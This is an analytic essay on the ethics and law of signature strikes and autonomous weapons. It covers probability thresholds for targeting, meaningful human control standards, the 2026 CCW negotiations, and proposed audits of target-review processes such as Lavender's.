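On 21 September 2015, coalition aircraft bombed the Razzo family's homes in Mosul, killing four people. Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* examines the coalition's own report, according to which drones had watched the homes for a total of 95 minutes over three days and recorded unarmed men opening a gate for cars. The coalition took this for "access control" at an Islamic State building. It didn't expect to see weapons, because the group hid them at such places. The article points out that men opening a gate are equally consistent with a family home, and that attackers should look for evidence inconsistent with one.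 Nothing in the report suggests that the coalition couldn't have kept watching.

An attacker can therefore use statistics and still respect the individual, but he must look for whatever might set this person apart from the others who match.

### How sure is sure enough?

A simple rule shows how the required certainty depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the person on the screen is a fighter. Call the moral weight of wrongly killing an innocent person K, and the weight of wrongly sparing a fighter S, which includes the harm he goes on to do. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − p)K, and holding fire has an expected cost of pS. Striking is better only if:

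(1 − p)K < pS, which means p > K ÷ (K + S)

| Weight of wrongly killing compared with wrongly sparing | Strike only if p is above |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times | 75% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 100 times | 99% |

The rule can also be used to work out the highest value a person could place on a life she chose to risk. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building for a modest commercial gain and kills a man trapped inside. If she thought there was an 80% chance that someone was in there, her choice implies that an innocent life is worth at most 1.25 times the profit. If she thought the chance was 1%, that limit rises to 100 times the profit.

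By the same reasoning, an army that strikes someone who is 90% likely to be a fighter counts a wrongful killing as at most nine times as bad as wrongly sparing a fighter. When an army works from a list, this limit depends on the person it attacks who is least likely to be a fighter. If only 60% of the people near the threshold of a 90% accurate list are fighters, bombing them implies that a wrongful killing is at most 1.5 times as bad.

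Lazar's main claim is that killing an innocent person is a graver wrong the more likely the killer thought it was that the victim was innocent. Taking the larger risk shows more disrespect for the victim. It also makes his safety depend more on luck, since a killer willing to take that risk would have gone ahead in many more situations. If Lazar is right, K rises with the probability of innocence. Suppose it rises steadily and doubles by the time innocence is certain. If K starts at 1, the threshold rises from 50% to about 59%. If K starts at 10, the threshold rises only from 90.9% to 91.6%. So Lazar's point matters most to attackers who were already willing to accept poor odds.

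### Should there be a minimum?

If S is large enough, the rule permits alarming killings. Suppose analysts suspect that a man is on his way to bomb a market, and they give wrongly sparing him four times the weight of wrongly killing him. The rule then permits them to kill him deliberately even if he is almost 80% likely to be a civilian.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, thinks this sort of result rules out any approach that only balances harms. He argues that killing is morally worse than letting die, and that killing a civilian intentionally is worse than doing so unintentionally. He therefore holds that, whatever the stakes, a soldier may not intentionally kill someone unless he reasonably believes that the person is a combatant. Above this minimum, the required certainty depends on how much harm an error would do. For targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat,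 Haque almost always requires conclusive reason to believe that they are combatants. He also requires soldiers to take whatever risks are needed to become that certain, or hold their fire. Most signature strikes on remote compounds and roads would have to meet this much higher standard.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a minimum standard of evidence but sets it at a preponderance of the evidence, or roughly more likely than not. It objects that Haque counts the same consideration twice by giving killing more weight than letting die when the evidence exceeds that minimum.

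Lazar would not set a special probability threshold for killing. He is a deontologist, who thinks some acts, such as killing one innocent person to save five, can be wrong even when they have the best outcome. In *In dubious battle* (2018), he argues that a standard like "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces insurmountable obstacles as a test for killing, and that deontologists do better to weigh moral reasons by their probability. One obstacle, which he describes in *Duty and Doubt*, is that probabilities depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. If a firefighter may ignore any danger below 1%, he can split a 5% chance of bad weather into ten kinds, each below 1%, and ignore them all.

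That is a good objection to ignoring small risks, but it has less force against Haque. The division between combatants and civilians isn't arbitrary, because it determines whether the killing is wrong. Lazar also observes that changing the weights can achieve anything a threshold does, so much of the dispute is about how to express the same conclusions. In practice, though, an official who wants to strike can always exaggerate the danger, and a minimum standard of evidence would force him to exaggerate the evidence as well.

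Some philosophers prefer separate principles for separate kinds of risk, and Lazar cites Renée Jorgensen Bolinger as an example. He doubts this will work, because people don't always know which kind of case they are in. Still, no general formula captures the fact that, in defensive killing, an attacker's mistake can be reasonable given what he saw and still be unfair to the person he killed. A man who points a toy gun at a police officer could easily have avoided the misunderstanding, but the travellers in Uruzgan had no way to do so because they didn't know what the drone crew was looking for.

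### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores everyone except the target. To include bystanders, let n be the number the strike is expected to kill and C the weight of each death. Striking is then better only if pS is greater than (1 − p)K + nC. An officer who is 90% sure of his target and expects to kill 20 bystanders can justify the strike only if he gives each bystander's death less than a twenty-second of the weight he gives the benefit of killing one fighter. If he gave the same weight to wrongly killing the target, the rule would let him fire at someone on an empty road who had only a 5% chance of being a fighter. An army that accepts such losses among bystanders can't consistently claim that it demands accuracy because it values civilian lives highly, unless it thinks that killing the wrong target is vastly worse than killing a bystander.

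The rule also has only two options, strike and spare, when the attacker can often wait. Suppose a man is 95% likely to be a fighter, with K at 10 and S at 1. Striking has an expected loss of 0.5 and sparing him 0.95, so the rule favors striking. But suppose another hour of watching would reveal 60% of innocent people to be innocent and let one target in ten get away. Watching, then striking if nothing turns up, has an expected loss of about 0.30. Waiting is best unless the chance of losing the target exceeds about 32%. A probability above the threshold therefore doesn't by itself justify firing now.

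In practice, the attackers choose the weights. The people who live under the drones would probably choose differently, but nobody asks them. S should also depend on what the particular fighter would do if he lived. With K at 10 and S at 1, the threshold is 91%, but for a foot soldier who is a tenth as dangerous, it rises to 99%. An Israeli officer defended brief checks by saying that junior militants weren't worth the manpower. Under this rule, junior militants require more careful checks, because the less an army gains from killing someone, the surer it needs to be.

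Analysts estimate p by interpreting intelligence, and *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* warns that their cognitive biases can make their confidence in an identification inaccurate. A precise rule is little help if an analyst puts p at 95% when the true figure is 60%.

Finally, the rule covers one strike at a time, while officials approve a signature for repeated use. *Anton's Game* (Lazar, 2016) examines how a deontologist should handle a risky choice that repeats. If each of 100 independent strikes on lone men has a 95% chance of hitting a fighter, there is less than a 1% chance that all of the dead will be fighters. The crew takes a 5% risk of killing an innocent man in each strike, but the official who approved the signature can expect about five such deaths.

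### Killing without anger

Critics who object to the process of killing people by category would still object if the weights were perfect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could be more humane than soldiers because they wouldn't seek revenge or get scared. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes a summary of this view, though the group campaigns against weapons that target people.

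Renic and Schwarz concede that angry, frightened soldiers commit atrocities, but they argue that some of the worst killing in history was cold and systematic. They trace such killing through colonial wars, Nazi classification of prisoners and American body counts in Vietnam. They argue that killing with autonomous weapons shares features with these cases, though they are careful not to equate it with genocide. They take these features from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. Authority makes people feel that the decision isn't theirs, routine gives them fewer occasions to wonder whether it is right, and dehumanisation makes the victims seem not to count. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) also draws on Kelman and warns of "moral deskilling". In the Tank interview *Elke Schwarz*, Schwarz extends the argument to decision-support systems such as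 Lavender.

The evidence from drones is mixed. Renic and Schwarz quote an American intelligence source who said of the people being hunted, "They have no rights. They have no dignity." The source added that to an analyst, each was just a "selector". But he was describing people whose names the analysts knew and had stopped using, so knowing their names did not prevent this attitude. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the dehumanisation was mainly at the policy level, and that many accounts of drone use stress its intimacy and psychological strain. Historical parallels make Renic and Schwarz's concern reasonable, but they can't show how much detachment a particular targeting system produces.

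### What a pattern could replace

When people judge whether someone matches a profile instead of judging the person, they may stop paying attention to reasons against killing him. The Uruzgan crew's resistance to reports of children supports this, but that crew had no classifier. Software could help if its designers made it search for signs of civilian life as thoroughly as for signs of fighters. Researchers would have to test each system with the people who use it to find out how it affects their judgment.

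Mercy is a different matter, because it means sparing someone it would be permissible to kill. The legal scholar Christof Heyns, whom Renic and Schwarz cite, objected that the target of an autonomous weapon has no way, "futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". But a man under an artillery barrage has no way to make that appeal either, nor can someone asleep in a compound appeal to a drone crew in Nevada. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, ask whether objections of this kind are distinct from objections to human-guided long-distance weapons.

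Renic and Schwarz answer that machines lack the capacity for restraint, which people have but often fail to use. They argue that the insult to human dignity comes from a process that can't weigh a person's moral worth, not from the wounds. Hardly any evidence is public on how often drone crews spared people they could have killed. Whether the possibility of mercy matters even if nobody ever shows it is a question of principle that casualty figures couldn't settle. That possibility may well matter, but the parent choosing between two ways of selecting targets would have good reason to give it up if doing so meant fewer innocent deaths.

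Killing on the basis of a pattern could also mean that nobody can answer for the choice to kill a particular man. Heller argues that autonomous weapons carry out rules that people have programmed and don't decide anything themselves. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete, because people also train such systems and may not understand the results. Signature strikes raise the same difficulty even without advanced software, because one person writes the signature and another confirms the match, possibly without either concluding that this man should die.

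Someone ought to be able to answer for each killing, and a low error rate doesn't make this principle less important. An investigator can establish whether anyone can do so in a given kill chain by asking each person what they decided and why. In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, Talbert and Wolfendale argue that the US military unjustifiably excuses the people involved when it describes civilian deaths as "honest errors". The military held nobody accountable for the Kabul strike.

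## Would signature strikes have met the human-control standards now proposed?

Signature strikes would have met the standards' requirements that a person approve an attack and be able to call it off, but would often have failed the requirements that someone know enough about the target or answer for the result. A typical signature strike could meet most of the requirements in the text that governments worked on in 2026.

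Governments and campaigners wrote these standards for autonomous weapons, so most of the standards don't formally cover a missile that a drone crew decides to fire. Signature strikes are still a useful test, because a standard that would have allowed an attack like the one at Datta Khel probably wouldn't stop a machine from making the same mistake.

### What the standards require

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in a paper on the United Kingdom's policy. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that this meant little unless the control was meaningful and covered each attack. That November it set out what such control involves. Those planning and carrying out an attack need adequate information about the target area, why the target was proposed, the mission's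 aim and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. In 2016 the group added that someone who presses a button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't in control in any substantive sense.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to work out what control consists of in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). On their account, a person at the trigger may lack control, and people may have control with nobody at the trigger. They set two conditions:

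- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a fact that should change the decision is different, the system should behave differently.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

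They use "system" to mean the people and procedures as well as the machines, so their conditions apply to a drone's kill chain with little adaptation.

The American standard comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate. US officials have said that it varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

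The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) defines as those that attack only the individual targets or specific target groups a human operator has selected, normally skip that review. Officials can waive the review in an emergency, though the Pentagon must now tell Congress when they do, according to a later edition of the primer. These rules govern how the military builds and approves weapons more than how commanders use them. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on the Pentagon's policy, identifies the use of lethal autonomous weapons as a gap and proposes rules on who may authorise a mission, what restrictions apply and who is accountable for it.

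The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is more concerned than the Pentagon with what a weapon attacks. Its "two-tier" approach would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest (ICRC, 2026). The bans would cover weapons whose effects the user can't predict and weapons that target people. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general joined the ICRC in calling for both bans in August 2026. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with supervision by people who can step in and switch the weapon off. It treats human control as the principle that should guide the drafting of a treaty, "even if 'human control' is not explicitly included as a requirement" (ICRC, 2026).

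The newest text comes from an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. In 2023 the treaty's members told the group to draw up, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

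Shortly before the group adopted the report by consensus, its Dutch chair recorded how members understood this paragraph. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people choose a category of targets but the system decides which members of it to attack. For the weapon not to count, people must have identified the particular group themselves, such as a certain military formation. By the same logic, only the people who match a signature to particular men have selected targets, not the official who approves the signature.

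In the draft that states took into the final week, paragraph 36, on human judgement and control, called for a responsible chain of command so that a human could assess whether an attack complied with the law and with ethical considerations. It also listed limits on the type of target, the time and area of operation, and the number and scale of attacks (Human Rights Watch (2026)). Other paragraphs required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and banned any whose effects users couldn't anticipate and limit as IHL requires. States changed the draft again before adopting it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the adopted report "heavily watered-down", so its requirements may be weaker than these.

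Members also disagree about whether paragraph 36 adds anything to existing law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair had moved the clause on human control in an earlier draft from the section restating IHL to the one on duties specific to autonomous weapons, which suggests a new duty. But Türkiye stated for the record in September that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", and that they don't require constant direct control of a weapon. Under Türkiye's reading, an attack that is lawful under existing IHL needs no extra human control.

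### A target profile is a signature fixed in advance

A weapon's sensors can't detect that something is a tank, so the designer builds the target profile from the heat, shape, metal or radio signals that tanks usually produce. Anything else that produces the same readings will also set off the weapon. An anti-personnel landmine has one of the crudest profiles, a few kilograms of pressure, so either a soldier or a child can set it off by stepping on it.

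The designer of a weapon aimed at fighters has the same problem as the official who writes a signature. No sensor can detect membership of an armed group, so the designer has to choose something fighters have in common, such as a human shape carrying a long object in a certain valley. Article 36 (2025) warns that biases in the design of such systems could discriminate against particular groups. A profile based on rifles would have an obvious bias of this kind in places like Yemen, where civilians carry them too.

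A weapon programmed to find one man's face would be closer to a personality strike than a signature strike. It would probably have its own errors, since phones and namesakes misled people hunting named men in Pakistan and Gaza. The Red Cross proposal, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would ban both kinds of weapon. Its clause covers any lethal autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents one or more people.

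The comparison between profiles and signatures has limits. In a signature strike, somebody still decides, shortly before the drone fires, that particular men fit the description. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may come when someone switches it on, in which case nobody would be there to recognise a wedding party that came down the road later.

A crew can also change its mind and hold fire, or sometimes steer a laser-guided missile away in the last seconds of flight. Some autonomous weapons keep a radio link so that an operator can do the same, but enemies can jam it. The ability to abort helps only if someone has a reason to use it. The ground commander in Uruzgan held off for hours and then allowed the attack, and the CIA operators who saw children in Kabul couldn't warn the strike team in time. A machine would at least apply the same profile throughout, whereas the Uruzgan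 crew decided that dawn prayers were suspicious only after it had decided that the travellers were Taliban.

Most autonomous weapons in service attack objects such as incoming missiles, radars and vehicles. Few civilian objects would match a profile for a warship. The ICRC paper also distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, from those that are military only because of how someone is using them. A civilian bus carrying troops may be a lawful target in the morning and an ordinary bus by the afternoon, though it looks the same. People are more like the bus, because their status can change while their appearance doesn't. A farmer who fires a mortar and goes home looks like any other farmer, and a soldier who is trying to surrender may still match the profile that made him a target.

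Finally, a signature strike is a single attack, whereas an autonomous weapon could stay switched on for weeks. Let f be the chance that the weapon wrongly matches a passing civilian, and n the number of times a civilian passes. If the chances are independent, then:

chance of at least one wrongful attack = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the weapon guards a track that 50 civilians use each day, and wrongly matches one in every 1,000 who pass. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 5% after a day and 78% after 30 days. The risk grows even though the profile and the error rate stay the same, so a commander can't judge it without deciding how long to leave the weapon on. An official who approves a signature for repeated use takes on the same kind of growing risk, although a crew has another chance to object before each strike.

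### Testing one strike

Suppose in 2010 a CIA drone follows a pickup carrying four armed men towards the Afghan border. Dennis Blair described this signature, and Heller thought its legality depended on the facts. Officials approved this kind of target months earlier. Analysts watch the men for two days and see no women or children. A senior officer then authorises the strike, and the crew fires a laser-guided missile. Nobody learns the men's names, and the CIA records them as "other militants". No public record describes a strike with exactly these details, but each is typical of the campaign.

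The table applies the standards as if they governed the whole kill chain, including the people in it, although their actual scope can be narrower. Directive 3000.09, for example, exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided missiles. The UN rows use the draft as it stood before the last changes.

| Standard | Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | People know why someone proposed this target | Met | The men fitted a description that the crew understood |
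| Article 36 | People have adequate information about the target's surroundings | Unclear | They had two days of video, but perhaps nothing about who lived or worked there |
| Article 36 | A person takes a positive action to attack | Met | An officer authorised the strike and the crew fired |
| Article 36 | Those responsible are accountable for the outcome | Not met | The programme was secret and nobody established who died |
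| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons and facts | Not met | The strike would have gone ahead if the men had been a merchant's guards |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracing: someone can understand what the system does | Unclear | Officials knew the signature, but their records hid how often it was wrong |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracing: that person can see that others may rightly blame them | Unclear | Outsiders don't know how the officials saw their own role |
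| Red Cross | The user can predict the weapon's effects | Met | The missile hits what the crew aims at |
| Red Cross | The target profile doesn't represent people | Not met | The signature describes armed men |
| Red Cross | The target is military by nature | Not met | A pickup is an ordinary civilian vehicle |
| Red Cross | People supervise the weapon and can intervene | Met | The crew could hold fire |
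| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment | Met | Several people could have refused |
| Directive 3000.09 | People who authorise or use the weapon follow the law of war | Unclear | It depends on where the men were going and what the evidence showed |
| UN draft | A responsible chain of command can assess the attack | Met | A senior officer reviewed it |
| UN draft | The attack has limits on target type, time, place and number | Met | It was one missile at one vehicle |
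| UN draft | Identification is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Unclear | Anyone could explain the match, but no one published a test of its reliability |

Some of these results are debatable. A critic could argue that a chain of command can't really assess an attack if nobody in it knows who the men are, and mark that condition as unclear. A defender could argue that officials were accountable to Congress in secret. But changing a few results wouldn't alter the general pattern.

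A formal approval is enough to satisfy Article 36's "positive action", the Red Cross's supervision requirement, the directive's rule on judgment and the UN draft's chain of command. The directive is especially easy to satisfy because it requires only that a weapon *allow* people to exercise judgment. The weapon still complies if they have the authority to refuse but never use it. An Israeli officer who approved one of Lavender's names in 20 seconds could also have refused it.

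The conditions on information, accountability and tracking require more than an approval. Tracking works much like sensitivity in the stadium case. If the men had not been fighters, they would still have had rifles and a truck and been driving towards the border. Unless two days of watching would probably have revealed that they weren't fighters, the decision wasn't responding to whether they were, which was the fact that mattered most.

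However, the answer depends on whose reasons count. If the officials were content to kill any armed man on that road, the kill chain did what they wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the relevant *moral* reasons, and whether the men were fighters is surely one of them. But a government could pass the test by defining the relevant reasons to suit its policy, so a treaty using this condition would have to specify them.

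Changing the example shows which conditions distinguish well-founded strikes from badly founded ones. Suppose the four men are firing a mortar at a military base. Approval, supervision and the chain of command are all still present, so these conditions give the same result as before. So does the Red Cross's ban on profiles of people, because the targets are still people. Tracking gives a different result, because the crew would almost certainly not have attacked if the men hadn't been fighting. Tracking is the most useful condition for judging a strike, and probably the hardest to put into a treaty.

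The Red Cross has a good reason for a ban that ignores this difference. In its working paper, it says it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating IHL, because they would endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also warns that police forces or armed groups might get hold of these weapons. If that is right, a rule that officials can't argue their way around may be worth having even if it sometimes forbids a lawful attack.

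That rule would cover only autonomous weapons, though. The UN group's description would not normally cover Lavender, which could not attack anyone by itself. Officers and pilots had to act on its list before any bombs fell. Because the chair emphasizes capability, a weapon that can attack by itself still counts as autonomous even if the army has someone approve each shot. But a manufacturer could avoid the rule by building a weapon that can't fire until somebody presses a button. That weapon could use the same profile of a fighter, and the person pressing the button could spend 20 seconds on each target.

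Writing in EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari suggests that the UN text might cover such software. Paragraph 25 covers combinations of weapons and technology "operating together" and drops the earlier requirement that the parts be functionally integrated. Software that feeds targets to a weapon might therefore be part of the system if that weapon can attack without a human. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended to go this far. A list like Lavender's would still fall outside the text if it went only to pilots.

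### What states decided in November 2026

No treaty contains any of these standards yet. Many members of the CCW hoped that the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 would start treaty negotiations. It ended on 21 November with a weaker decision, which gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. States will decide whether the instrument should be legally binding only after it is drafted (JURIST).

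Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. In October they had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the question, suggested taking until 2028, with 15 days of talks each year. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

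The CCW works by consensus, which in practice lets any member block a decision. Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened over the week. A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, the diplomatic sign for disagreement. On Friday afternoon the text became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning it was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by half past three.

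Russia argues that existing IHL governs autonomous weapons and that any rules must take account of states' defence interests. The United States wanted voluntary norms and opposed an immediate move to treaty prohibitions. In March, Reuters had reported, in an article carried by ThePrint, that both countries thought existing law was sufficient. Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions and that new rules should cover cases where a machine decides.

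Signature strikes provide evidence both for and against adding new rules. If Heller is right, existing law already forbade attacking men only because they were armed in territory that al-Qaeda controlled. A government that ignored that rule might ignore a new one too. But the law on direct participation in hostilities is general enough that US officials could decide in secret which behaviour counted as participation. They would have found it much harder to reinterpret a ban on target profiles that represent people. The record is therefore evidence for specific rules over general ones, though it can't show that the United States or Russia would obey them.

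The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, and again called for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Elke Schwarz, whose work with Renic links such weapons to earlier systematic killing, called it a "damp squib outcome". The critics have the better case on substance, because states dropped the words that would have committed them to prohibitions, and either Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028. But the group now has a mandate to draft an instrument, rather than only list its possible elements.

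The September report would have been a weak basis for a treaty anyway. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that it did not fully reflect the group's progress, though it was enough to start negotiations. In August, the Red Cross had complained that the draft did not ban weapons that target people, and that states had removed a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which was still in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) of the previous December. The ban and the limit are two of the four conditions that the strike on the pickup clearly failed.

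Countries that want a treaty sooner could try to get around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of members can call a conference to consider a new protocol. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. The convention has 128 members, so a majority is 65, and the 66 could reach it only if no more than one of them refused to act without Russia and the United States. The conference might still decide by consensus. The other option is to negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty.

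## What would a stronger standard require, and could anyone check it?

A government can satisfy most of the standards discussed in Geneva by showing that someone could have refused an attack. A stronger standard would require evidence that this person could recognise a wrong target and would have stopped the strike. An army could collect that evidence fairly easily. Having outsiders check it is much harder, and the United States has cut back the office that might have collected it.

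### Turning the failures into requirements

Each requirement in the table answers a failure described earlier. Researchers have argued for a few of them in print. Verhelst and colleagues wanted different methods to cross-check surveillance software, and Andersin (2025) concluded in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* that commanders need enough time to verify software-generated targets. The other requirements are inferences from the record.

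| Requirement | Failure it answers | Origin | What to measure | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence independent of the classifier | Analysts checked SKYNET's matches mostly against more phone records | Verhelst and colleagues | Share of approved files with a source the software never used | Cite a watch list that repeats the same suspicion |
| A minimum review time and a cap on cases | Some reviews in Gaza took 20 seconds | Andersin for the time; the cap is an inference | Minutes per file and files per shift | Leave the file open and do something else |
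| A named person sets the threshold and answers for it | Officers lowered Lavender's threshold when targets ran short | Inference | A log of every change and the wrong matches expected from it | Retrain the software, which changes the list but not the threshold |
| Recorded reasons and dissent | In Uruzgan, two children became "two possible children" | Inference | Share of objections that reach the approver word for word | Paste in stock reasons and object only by phone |
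| The unidentified dead count as unknown | US agencies recorded unknown men as enemies | Inference, though New America did this for disputed deaths | Share of the dead whom investigators have identified | Accept thin evidence as identification |
| Audits of error after strikes | The CIA listed one civilian among about 600 dead | Inference, though the Pentagon planned harm assessments in 2022 | Share of audited strikes where the identification was wrong | Audit only the strikes with good evidence |

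Independent evidence probably matters most, because even a weak check that uses new facts can improve a list more than a long review of the old ones. An army could also have reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the software's score. In Holbrook's experiment, people were more accurate before they received the robot's assessment than after. But if every file comes from the software's list, reviewers will know the software flagged each person even when the score is hidden, so some files would have to be about people it hadn't flagged.

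A cap on the number of cases per reviewer might achieve very little without a minimum time for each case. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name dealt with dozens a day. At ten minutes each, 48 names would fill an eight-hour shift, so he might have stayed under a cap of 48 while still spending 20 seconds on each. More time also helps only if reviewers use it to look for evidence against the match, which the team in Kabul didn't do in eight hours.

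Andersin also wants commanders to understand the software better. In the Altoona Mirror (2026), the researcher Helen Toner asked how the Pentagon could introduce AI tools quickly while training operators not to trust them too much. Judging by Horowitz and Kahn's results, a short course might make operators trust the tools too much.

The person who sets the threshold should have to take responsibility in writing for the errors they expect it to produce. In the invented Lavender example, the officer who lowered the threshold would have had to sign a statement that he expected 4,800 of the 12,000 added names to be wrong. That is harder than changing a number when a superior is demanding targets.

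An objection should hold up the strike until someone with authority answers it in writing, because recording dissent isn't enough by itself. The screeners in Uruzgan typed their warning about children into a chat room, which later helped the investigator but didn't protect the travellers. Under this rule, auditors could count how often the people who objected turned out to be right.

If the military had counted the unidentified dead as unknown, Operation Haymaker's records might have shown 19 intended targets and up to 136 unknown people, instead of 155 enemies. Officials could still avoid such a rule by leaving a whole campaign out of the count. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the Pentagon's count for 2025 included no deaths from the boat strikes.

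Audits should cover a random sample of strikes, because complaints mostly come from places where survivors can reach a journalist. If 10% of strikes hit the wrong person, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. But if auditors find no errors in 50 strikes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Auditors also need new evidence, such as interviews at the site, because if they only watch the original video, they will probably see what the crew saw.

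### Testing reviewers with known mistakes

A unit's rejection rate doesn't show how many wrong targets its reviewers approve. Suppose they reject 50 of 10,000 proposed targets, or 0.5%. The software may have listed only 50 wrong names, all of which the reviewers caught. Or it may have listed 1,000 wrong names, of which they caught 50 and approved 950.

Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong, and d the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject. If they never reject a correct one, then:

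rejection rate = e × d

We can't work out both e and d from the rejection rate alone, but a test can measure d. Someone outside the unit mixes in 100 files on known civilians without telling the reviewers which ones. If the reviewers reject 98 of them, the list is probably about as good as it looks. If they reject only five, d is about 5%, and around 10% of the original list is wrong.

This estimate is rough because it rests on 100 test files. Five rejections are consistent with a d from about 1.6% to 11.3%, which would put the list's error rate between about 4% and 30%. Even so, the commander would already know that the reviewers were missing nearly all the errors.

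Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Using the method on target lists is an inference from the record, and choosing the false cases would be the difficult part. The Israeli officers who listened only for a male voice would have rejected every woman, so they would have scored perfectly on a test made up of women. The false cases should be people the software is likely to misidentify, such as a reporter who calls militants or a man using his brother's old phone. The test also needs some confirmed fighters, or reviewers could pass it by rejecting everyone.

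A test file must never lead to a strike. Files about invented people are safer than files about real ones, and whoever runs the test has to remove any file a reviewer approves before it reaches anyone who can fire. The files should arrive throughout the year, because commanders could otherwise warn reviewers to be careful on test days.

### Should the rules cover software that only recommends?

The text that states are working on would probably leave out decision-support systems like Lavender, even though they come closest to autonomous targeting among the systems we have much evidence about.

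The main argument for a treaty covering weapons whose strikes a person approves hastily is that such approval does little to reduce the danger to civilians, so the treaty shouldn't reward armies for adding it.

One argument against a broad rule is that almost anything can support a decision. The definition that Andersin quotes covers computerised tools that help people make complex decisions by presenting relevant information, so it would include a digital map. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues similarly point out in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that any information a person assesses might influence their decision. Opponents can also argue that IHL already binds commanders whatever tools they use, and that adding software to the treaty talks could make them fail. A broad rule might also restrict tools that protect civilians. Andersin thinks that facial recognition can help armies identify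 people accurately and comply with IHL, depending on where they use it.

The problem of definition is the easiest to solve. A rule could cover only software that proposes people or places to attack, though borderline cases would remain. Andersin describes an Israeli system, Fire Factory, that takes targets people have already approved, ranks them, assigns them to aircraft and proposes a schedule. It doesn't add targets to the list, but its schedule affects how old the intelligence is at the time of the strike.

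A better rule would apply to the target list, whoever or whatever drew it up. An analyst's rule of thumb and a software score would have to meet the same requirements, which would have covered the strike at Datta Khel. The political objection is harder to answer, since Russia and the United States resisted binding rules even for weapons that fire by themselves. For now, governments are more likely to adopt such requirements as national policy, which a later government can withdraw.

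### What happened to the American safeguards

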